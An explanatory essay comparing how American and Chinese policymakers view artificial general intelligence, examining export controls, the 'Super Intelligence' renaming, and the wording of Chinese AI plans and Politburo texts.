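# Why Chinese and American policymakers disagree about artificial general intelligence but largely agree about quantum, fusion and space

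## The puzzle and the terms needed to follow it

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments count it among their most important national projects. They are also rivals in quantum technology (computers, sensors and communications that use the behaviour of single particles), nuclear fusion (power from the reaction that heats the sun) and space. American officials and companies often talk about AI as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Chinese officials rarely mention AGI, and when they do, it is often hard to tell what they mean by it.

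Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, described this puzzle in *Does China care about AGI?* He published the essay on 15 February 2026 in his newsletter, High Capacity. He wrote that policymakers in the two capitals have similar views of what is at stake in quantum, fusion and space, even if they develop the technology differently. They also agree that AI is important, but their views of it otherwise differ. In his account, Washington follows a "race to the bomb" logic, in which a China that reached AGI first would upend the balance of power. That fear became a key rationale for US export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. He found nothing similar in Beijing. RAND, an American research organisation, drew much the same contrast eight months earlier in *Full Stack* (2025), a paper on Chinese industrial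 policy.

AGI is a familiar idea in China, which makes the government's silence about it odder. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Chan that AGI was his firm's goal. Semafor reported in *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* that DeepSeek and its competitor Zhipu are now expanding with AGI as their stated aim. Beijing therefore differs on AGI from its own companies as well as from Washington, and a quotation from a Chinese founder is poor evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

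The puzzle is also narrower than it may sound, because Beijing does see AI as a contest. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a first-mover advantage among the aims of *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), its national plan for "new-generation" AI. A top Chinese official quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official now at MIT, said he thought the race was more "baked into" the dynamic in China than in the United States, where he saw it mostly as a justification that officials attach to policies afterwards. Chan's point still holds, since the Chinese statements are about AI in general and not AGI.

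Chan discusses quantum, fusion and space in only one sentence and offers no evidence that the two governments agree about them, so this half of the puzzle needs testing as much as the claim about AGI does.

### AGI and its neighbours

People who use the term AGI roughly agree on what it means but not on where it begins. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives the usual definition, human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets the bar at human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Semafor defined it as AI that exceeds human capabilities, which many people would call something else. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go is not AGI, because it can do nothing else. A system that could take over an accountant's job one month and a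 paralegal's the next, learning each as a new employee would, probably is AGI. There is no agreed test for the cases in between. Edelman doesn't expect an announcement when AGI arrives, and he thinks one can argue that a form of it already exists.

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such a system might, for example, find in an afternoon proofs and medicines that whole professions had missed for decades. In a speech that Chan quotes, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, distinguished ASI from AGI. He described AGI as a starting point and a superintelligence that can improve itself as the next stage. Since September 2026, the White House has made the term less clear by using "Super Intelligence", with capitals, as a name for AI in general.

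Many people expect recursive self-improvement to drive AI through these stages. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Suppose a model takes six months to design and test its successor, and that more capable successor needs only three. If the pattern holds, progress soon becomes extremely fast, which is called an intelligence explosion. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian calls recursive self-improvement the leading American laboratories' dominant working theory of how AGI gets built. She says the theory also shapes American thinking about China, because if automated AI research is the decisive factor, the country that starts the loop first wins.

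Winning in that sense means gaining a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals cannot recover from it. The usual comparison is the atomic bomb, which gave America an enormous lead but not a decisive one. The Asia Society noted in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years.

AI can also be seen as a "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for technologies such as electricity, whose benefits come from spreading through the whole economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from the first electric motors until they rebuilt the shop floor around them. On this view, a country benefits from AI through diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use by firms, households and the state, and it hardly matters who develops it first.

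### One Chinese term with two senses

The Chinese term for AI is 人工智能. Adding 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") in front gives 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or AI that is not limited to one task, such as a chatbot that can both draft and translate letters. "General AI" is the safest English translation because it can also have either meaning.

The term first appeared in a Politburo readout in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. These readouts are official summaries of meetings of the Party's top decision-making body. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translated the sentence as a call to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence". The South China Morning Post used "artificial general intelligence" in a story that The Star carried as *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*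 (2023). Heide's wording could mean that the Politburo was telling officials to take versatile software seriously, whereas the newspaper's wording refers to a machine as capable as a person.

A couple of months later People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the term in an article titled, in Chan's translation, "Focusing on General AI Development". The writer described specialised AI (专用人工智能) as completing specific tasks with a particular set of algorithms, and general AI as taking in text, images and speech together and drawing on related experience and knowledge to solve new problems creatively. Chan reads this as closer to "general-purpose AI" than to AGI as Americans understand it. So does the sceptic in *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The sceptic adds that the People's Daily writer put general AI at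 an early stage.

That reading is only half convincing. The writer also called general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能) and compared its reasoning with a person's. "Strong AI" is an ambitious term, and Chinese engineers have used it for AGI. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) prints the Chinese term beside the English acronym. On the other hand, the People's Daily commentary reported by the South China Morning Post, probably the same article, listed office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology as the areas to benefit. The article seems to describe something close to AGI in ability, but it gives no date and mentions no intelligence explosion or race. It is better evidence of a lack of urgency than of a different concept of AGI.

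William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reject the distinction. They told Mercy Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. The term's origin supports them, since the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Still, a pattern across thousands of documents does not prove what the drafters of one readout meant. Chan points out that when Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI in 2023, it offered the same support for computing power, data and models that any Chinese AI policy offers.

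Chinese scholars have also noticed how loosely the term is used. Yan Hongxiu, in *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on what is "general" about general AI, distinguishes "not confined to one field" from "similar to human intelligence". Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, complains that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of general AI.

The date of a text also matters. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, lists the exploration of paths toward 通用人工智能 separately from work on general-purpose large models (通用大模型). Qian argues that the modest reading, safe enough for 2017, has become hard to sustain. The Chinese term for "general-purpose technology", 通用技术, also contains 通用, and one writer can easily hold both ideas. In *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a People's Daily article of February 2025, Gao Wen placed the world in a transition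 from weak to strong AI, according to ChinaTalk. He also described AI as having the traits of a typical 通用技术, according to the Chinese text reposted by the website Laoyaoba.

### Who makes policy, and which texts count

The White House sets the direction through executive orders, strategies and the president's own remarks. The Commerce Department writes and enforces the export controls. Congress passes laws, controls spending and holds hearings, such as the one in April 2026 at which Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Cabinet secretaries also speak for the administration. The Brookings podcast opened with clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the United States an AI superpower and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum insisting that it cannot lose "the AI arms race". Neither mentioned AGI in his clip, and American officials who talk of a race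 may not mean a race to AGI.

In China, authority runs from the Party to the state. The Politburo, led by Xi Jinping, sets the general direction. It had 24 members in 2023 and brings together senior figures from the Party, the government and the army. The State Council turns that direction into plans. It addressed the 2017 AI plan to every provincial government and ministry, with an instruction to carry it out. Below the State Council, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology funds projects and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, are also involved in AI. Local governments do much of the practical work. Beijing's municipal measures followed the 2023 Politburo meeting within weeks, and RAND lists state-backed laboratories and pilot zones set up by local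 governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen.

A Politburo readout is therefore the most authoritative public evidence of an official Chinese view. The Politburo also holds study sessions, where an outside expert leads a discussion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington considers these sessions important signals of what the leadership cares about. The state news agency Xinhua's account of the session on AI, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes the phrase "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" in its headline. Ministries' funding calls show how the bureaucracy understood the message. ChinaTalk found that after the 2023 meeting, the industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

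People start to disagree about how much weight to give lower-ranking texts. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning about 智能爆发, which some readers translate as "intelligence explosion" and others as the looser "intelligence burst". The blogger jacquesthibs noted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that some may see the warning as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

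### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about whether China "believes in AGI" conflates whether AGI is possible, whether it is near, and whether building it first would give a country a decisive advantage. For example, ChinaTalk's definition of "AGI-pilled" combines the first two, describing someone who thinks AGI is possible in principle and likely within years, not decades.

Other writers treat the questions separately. CNAS considers how AGI would affect the rivalry without judging whether or when it will come. The Asia Society challenges the third question directly, arguing that AI development has no clear finish line. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, an article in a Chinese computing journal, discusses when AGI might arrive and whether present methods can reach it. It rejects AGI built on language models as the main goal in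 favour of "trustworthy and usable AI", but keeps a place for AGI in data centres beside specialised systems. It is therefore possible to take AGI seriously without organising a country's AI policy around it.

The American case for racing holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If AGI is impossible, there is nothing to race for. If it is forty years away, the chips China buys this year matter little. If a country that gets there a year late still receives most of the benefit, a lead brings money but not supremacy. Beijing has reason to stay out of the race if it answers no to any one of the questions, and it has not said which.

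The competing explanations mostly differ over that missing answer. Chinese leaders may doubt that AGI is close, or that today's methods lead to it. They may regard AI as a general-purpose technology that no country wins and in which a latecomer can catch up. Chan cites both this view and doubt about timing. Or circumstances may explain more than beliefs do. China is short of advanced chips and capital, while American companies have promoted the story of a race that suits their interests, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Hannas and Chang instead believe that both countries have the same endgame in mind and that observers have exaggerated the difference.

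Opinion on this has been changing. In *How China Thinks About AI* (September 2026), Derek Thompson recalled a long period in which several experts insisted that China was not AGI-pilled. Any explanation must also account for the other half of Chan's comparison, the broad agreement on quantum, fusion and space. Doubt about when AGI will arrive can hardly be enough by itself, since nobody knows when fusion power will arrive either.

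## What Washington has said and done about AGI

The chip export controls come closer than any other American policy on Chinese AI to Chan's "race to the bomb" logic. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reasons it gave in public did not depend on AGI. The Commerce Department said China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made a broader argument in a speech the month before. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. That policy would be sensible whether one expected AGI or only better weapons.

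Officials' private views are harder to establish. Transformer, relying partly on reporting by WIRED, traces the controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became technology advisers in the White House. By its account, worry about AGI was part of the motive from the start. After ChatGPT came out, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* similarly describes much of the chip policy as resting on a presumption that AI could soon reach a point of rapid self-improvement.

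Both are reconstructions by outsiders. If these ideas only spread through the administration after ChatGPT, they better explain why Biden's officials kept tightening the controls in 2023 and 2024 than why the controls began.

The best evidence comes from Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, a few weeks after leaving office, he appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in an episode called "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He said he disliked the term but expected systems that fit it within a couple of years, quite likely while Trump was president. He also thought American leadership was essential because he expected these systems to bring large economic, military and intelligence benefits. So at least one senior official believed that AGI was both possible and near, though his argument for staying ahead is weaker than the claim that the first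 country to build AGI wins permanently. Sullivan sounded more alarmed in an interview with Axios in his last days in office. He warned that the next few years would settle whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

Biden's formal policy was more cautious than either man. In his national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, he told agencies to keep the United States ahead in developing advanced AI, to use it in defence and intelligence, and to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a top intelligence priority. He also assigned the government's AI Safety Institute to test new models that companies volunteered. The memorandum concerns "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, and sets no goal of reaching AGI. When Sullivan presented it at the National Defense University, he said the government had to prepare for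 the full range of ways AI might develop. Officials could support such a policy whether or not they privately expected AGI soon.

### Congress and the Manhattan Project

The most explicit official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress but cannot start such a race itself. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of that definition is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

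They also suggested that, under the programme, Congress would authorise and fund broad multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for deciding whose orders suppliers must fill first. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He has since joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state, according to Transformer.

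In its next full defence bill, Congress created a committee instead of taking up the idea. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, track adversaries' progress, and propose how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report is due in early 2027.

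AGI has therefore entered American law, but only as a subject for planning. Congress would presumably have wanted more than a report if it believed a rival was about to gain an unrecoverable lead. But few governments write the term into a statute at all, and Congress would not have asked the Pentagon to monitor other countries' progress towards AGI if it thought AGI was a fantasy.

### Trump's race without a finish line

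The Trump administration still uses the word "race" but has changed what it refers to. "America's AI Action Plan", which the White House published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In his introduction, quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Trump wrote that breakthroughs in "these fields" could "reshape the global balance of power". He was writing about transformative technologies, with AI as his example, and not making the AGI argument, though the sentence sounds like it out of context. A president could say the same of quantum computing without anyone concluding that he expected a decisive advantage.

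The plan's measures mostly concern adoption and sales. Just Security compared it with the action plan that China released the same month and found both governments trying to spread AI through their own economies, support open models and win markets abroad. The American plan includes "full-stack" export packages, in which the government helps companies sell several AI technologies together, and test sites where firms can try out AI under lighter regulation. It also includes government testing of models for cyber and biological risks. It sets no AGI target. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", defining victory in terms that fit the plan well: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country can gain or lose that kind of lead gradually, one customer at a time, without anyone reaching a finish line.

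In August 2025 Sacks also argued against the AGI story on X. He wrote that the "doomer" forecasts had wrongly assumed a rapid take-off, in which the best model would improve itself and leave every competitor behind, whereas he saw the leading models clustering at similar levels of performance. He was rejecting the intelligence explosion, and with it the main reason for thinking that a small lead would become permanent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

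These remarks show that a person could run AI policy in the White House while believing that much of the AGI argument was mistaken, which is evidence against treating the argument as Washington's settled belief. They do not establish what the whole administration thinks, or what it thinks now. Transformer describes the administration's officials as divided on AGI. Sacks has since given up the czar's role, although he still advises the president, according to AFP's report in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

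Chip policy is better evidence of what Washington believes about AGI than speeches are, because it involves trade-offs. If getting to AGI first would not settle the contest, the case for denying China chips is much weaker, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. It is hard to imagine a president who believed in a decisive race to AGI letting China buy chips this powerful in return for a share of the sales. But he still kept the newest chips from China, so the older reasoning has not disappeared.

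The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to the Commission's Manhattan Project, and the order itself makes the comparison. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that joins the government's supercomputers and scientific data, trains AI models on them and uses AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. Automated research also drives recursive self-improvement, so the mission would appeal to people who believe in AGI. But the order's stated purpose is to speed up discovery in other sciences, and its priority fields include fusion and quantum information science. The order treats AI as a tool for winning contests in fields where, according to Chan, the two governments already see the stakes in similar terms.

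By mid-2026 the administration was also treating the most advanced models as a danger. An order that Trump signed that June told agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). It asked companies to give the government access to such models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Officials were evidently worried about what the next model might be able to do. They could worry about this without holding any view about AGI, since a model that can break into a power company's network is a problem whatever else it can do.

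### "Super Intelligence" with capital letters

From September 2026, the phrase "super intelligence" in official American documents is weak evidence of a belief in superintelligence, because it may simply mean artificial intelligence. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the country should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made the change binding on the executive branch. The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents wherever the law allows.

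Section 3 of Trump's order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already covers as "artificial intelligence". That law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which includes an ordinary spam filter. The order's opening could still pass for a declaration that superintelligence has arrived. Trump states there that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and that they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

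The new name seems to have been chosen for presentation. Hindustan Times reported that it was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's own explanation: "it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

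The definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities described in the order's opening, and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A narrower definition, limited to systems far beyond human ability, would give the phrase some value as evidence.

Officials have used "super intelligence" simply as a substitute for "artificial intelligence". In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose work includes tackling fraud and other unlawful conduct involving AI. According to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, it takes over the work of the department's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, created in January. The term has not caught on outside government. Hindustan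 Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that on 28 November Trump complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial", and that he claimed the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory.

Like 通用人工智能 in Chinese documents, "Super Intelligence" in American documents can now mean more than one thing, and readers need the surrounding text to tell which sense the writer intended.

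### The Accord and the Force

Two initiatives followed that carry the new name, and both concern AI in general. Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the same day as the order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted six companies and described the agreement as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure they do not break into outside systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor are to check that these controls work, and a board committee is to oversee the whole process. The government does not appoint the auditors or set a common test.

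iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that companies and officials met in early December to discuss the Accord's next steps. The companies promised to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This policy favours speed and lets the companies decide what goal to pursue.

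Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Trump tasked it with coordinating the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Force will not do AI research itself and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

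Putting the intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI as a national security matter, and Clayton can sound like a believer in the race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, though in the quoted remark he did not say first at what. Trump's post compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and the Internet, which many consider it to be bigger than. Those are general-purpose technologies, and although Britain industrialised first and grew very rich, other countries caught up. A president who thought of AGI as a weapon would more naturally have compared it with the atomic bomb.

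### Whose race is it?

Research institutes have examined superintelligence, in the older sense, more closely than the government has in any of these documents. RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) proposes a strategy for what it calls an uncertain path to superintelligence. RAND initiated the work and paid for it from its own income and donations, so the paper is advice to Washington rather than a statement of government policy. It compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global moratorium, and a form of deterrence in which the United States halts its own frontier work and, if necessary, destroys foreign programmes. It concludes that the country should avoid committing early to any of the seven.

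Their reason is that too much is unknown. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists the paper's five main uncertainties, including whether any single actor can build a decisive lead. If one can, RAND's researchers reason, going it alone may make sense for the United States. If AI spreads too easily for that, nobody can use it to dictate terms to the world. The American case for racing depends on a decisive lead being possible, which is an open question even at RAND, an institute with a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, criticizes current American policy for mostly resembling the strategy that RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety.

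The clearest descriptions of a national sprint to AGI come from people outside government, many of whom oppose it. Deanna Lee, host of RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), said that Washington and Silicon Valley increasingly see AGI as a geopolitical race. Her guests, Frelinger and Mueller, had warned in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage, would itself endanger the United States. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* attributes to "national security circles" the belief that the contest is a sprint which the next few years will decide, and recommends a long-term effort to spread the use of AI instead. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* calls the AI Action Plan a strategy for AGI that echoes the race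 for the atomic bomb. The plan's text does not support that, although its language about dominance makes the mistake understandable.

These writers are not inventing the belief, since they talk to officials, and "national security circles" include many people who move in and out of government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a version of it. The paper warns that destabilising advances in AI could rupture the balance of power, and proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Washington's views are hard to separate from Silicon Valley's here, and companies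 have had their own reasons for blurring the difference.

The Pentagon requests far less money for AI than American companies spend on it. Its request for AI of every kind roughly doubled from $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, which also quotes Chan as saying that American companies are pouring hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres to create AGI. The government helps these companies by removing regulation and speeding up construction, which may be all the help they need. Arguably, it therefore has no reason to run its own AGI programme, and the lack of one shows little about its beliefs. But helping an industry build data centres is also compatible with almost any view of AGI, including Krishnan's.

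The claim that Washington is racing to AGI therefore fairly describes some Biden officials' private reasoning, one advisory commission's proposal, and what the leading companies say they are doing. It does not describe federal spending, and the only legal measures it fits are the export controls. It fits those imperfectly, because the government justified them on military grounds and Trump later relaxed them. The present administration wants to lead the world in AI but has seldom said that the lead must end in AGI. Chan's contrast between Washington and Beijing holds best for 2023 and 2024, when the people writing American chip policy took AGI seriously and nothing comparable was visible in Beijing.

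## What Beijing's documents say about general AI

Six central texts have done the most to set the direction of Chinese AI policy since 2017. Only three of them use the term 通用人工智能 (general AI), each in a single phrase: the State Council's 2017 plan, a Politburo text from April 2023, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The term is absent from Xi Jinping's remarks at the Politburo's two study sessions on AI, in 2018 and 2025, and from the State Council's AI+ initiative, an August 2025 plan to put AI to use across the economy, public services and government.

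### From a research topic to a Politburo sentence

The State Council's 2017 phrase is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". It comes last in a list of research topics that includes cognitive computing and decision-making with incomplete information. The State Council wanted work on theory and set no goal of building a general AI system. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which argues that Beijing does have an AGI programme, also cites a passage on AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalisation capabilities". But machine-learning researchers want every model to generalise, meaning that it works on data outside its training set. Even a face-recognition program has to work on photographs it wasn't trained on.

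The plan's best-known goal, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, did not require AGI. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate, the government "AI megaproject" that followed came to only $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects.

Xi used bolder language at the October 2018 study session, calling AI 赢得全球科技竞争主动权的重要战略抓手, an important strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He told scientists to venture into the 无人区, the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI, and asked for 变革性、颠覆性突破, "transformative, disruptive breakthroughs". All of this could refer to AGI or to narrower technology such as driverless cars. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that Beijing's priorities in those years were facial recognition, surveillance, autonomous driving and industrial automation, all specialised uses.

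In April 2023, at one of its regular meetings on the economy, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to the development of general AI, foster an ecosystem for innovation and take care to prevent risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). The sentence included no target, budget or deadline.

The general AI projects in the industry ministry's funding call that followed aimed for data centres with just 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. A thousand GPUs are enough for a university group to do useful research, but too few to win a race to AGI.

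Two years later, the modest sense of the term was still in official use. That April, CCID (2025), a research institute under the same ministry, produced slides on the state of the "general AI industry" (通用人工智能产业). The slides open with the size of the world market for large language models. This industry already has customers and revenue, so "general AI" here can't mean AGI in the American sense.

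### The targets are for using AI

Xi returned to AI at the study session of April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. He called AI a "strategic technology" (战略性技术) and told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". But nothing in the original phrase means "decisive". 先机 is an early opening, and the whole phrase means roughly "get in first and gain the upper hand". A Chinese leader could say the same about electric cars, so the phrase does not imply that Xi expects AI to bring a decisive advantage.

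He asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and for an AI hardware and software base that is 自主可控, "independent and controllable". One would expect this from a government that worries about its dependence on American chips, whatever it thinks of AGI.

The AI+ initiative has the grandest language of the six texts. The State Council wrote that AI would 重塑人类生产生活范式 ("reshape the paradigm of human production and life") and bring about a revolutionary leap in productive forces. Its targets are much more ordinary. The adoption rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2027, AI should also be widely used in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an 智能经济 ("intelligent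 economy") and 智能社会 ("intelligent society").

The devices the State Council had in mind include AI phones and computers, connected cars and household robots. China could reach both percentages with models no better than today's, but would miss them if it built AGI and kept it in a laboratory.

One part of AI+ overlaps with what American laboratories want from AGI. The State Council called for faster development of foundation models for science and a 人工智能驱动的新型科研范式, a "new AI-driven paradigm of research". Like Trump's Genesis Mission, this is a plan to speed up science in general. The Chinese plan doesn't mention AI systems designing their successors.

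Officials have passed the adoption targets down to local governments. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government repeats the 90% adoption target for 2030 in its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) and adds a local one, an AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. The premier has also concentrated on use in his annual work reports. He mentioned AI phones and computers in 2025 and called for faster adoption of agents in 2026, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

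### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, at the end of a session that ran from 5 to 12 March 2026, according to Janes. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip sales. The previous plan was finished in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

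The final text of the Plan mentions general AI in chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms, with the clause "explore development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The clause follows a call to encourage multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence (many systems working together).

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the research topic in the 2017 plan doesn't count as a mention. AI Safety in China called the AGI clause the most novel addition on AI, but also deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method.

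The ambitious sense of the term fits better here than it did in 2023, since Chinese companies already had many versatile chatbots and the Plan deals with large models separately. The drafters had little reason to call for exploration unless they meant something that did not exist yet. They may have borrowed the wording from Beijing's city government, which used 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to general AI", in 2023 and listed robots and systems modelled on the brain as those paths. If the national drafters meant the same paths, they were treating AGI as a real but distant research goal and were not relying on ever larger language models to reach it.

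People disagree about how much the plan's half-sentence on AGI matters. In the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant argued that drafters who give AGI so little space in a 140-page document probably don't understand what it means. Someone replied that a five-year plan sets top-level priorities, which are usually tied to criteria for promotion. That would make even a short mention important to an ambitious official. But officials can only earn credit for results their superiors can check, and the clause on AGI contains no number or date.

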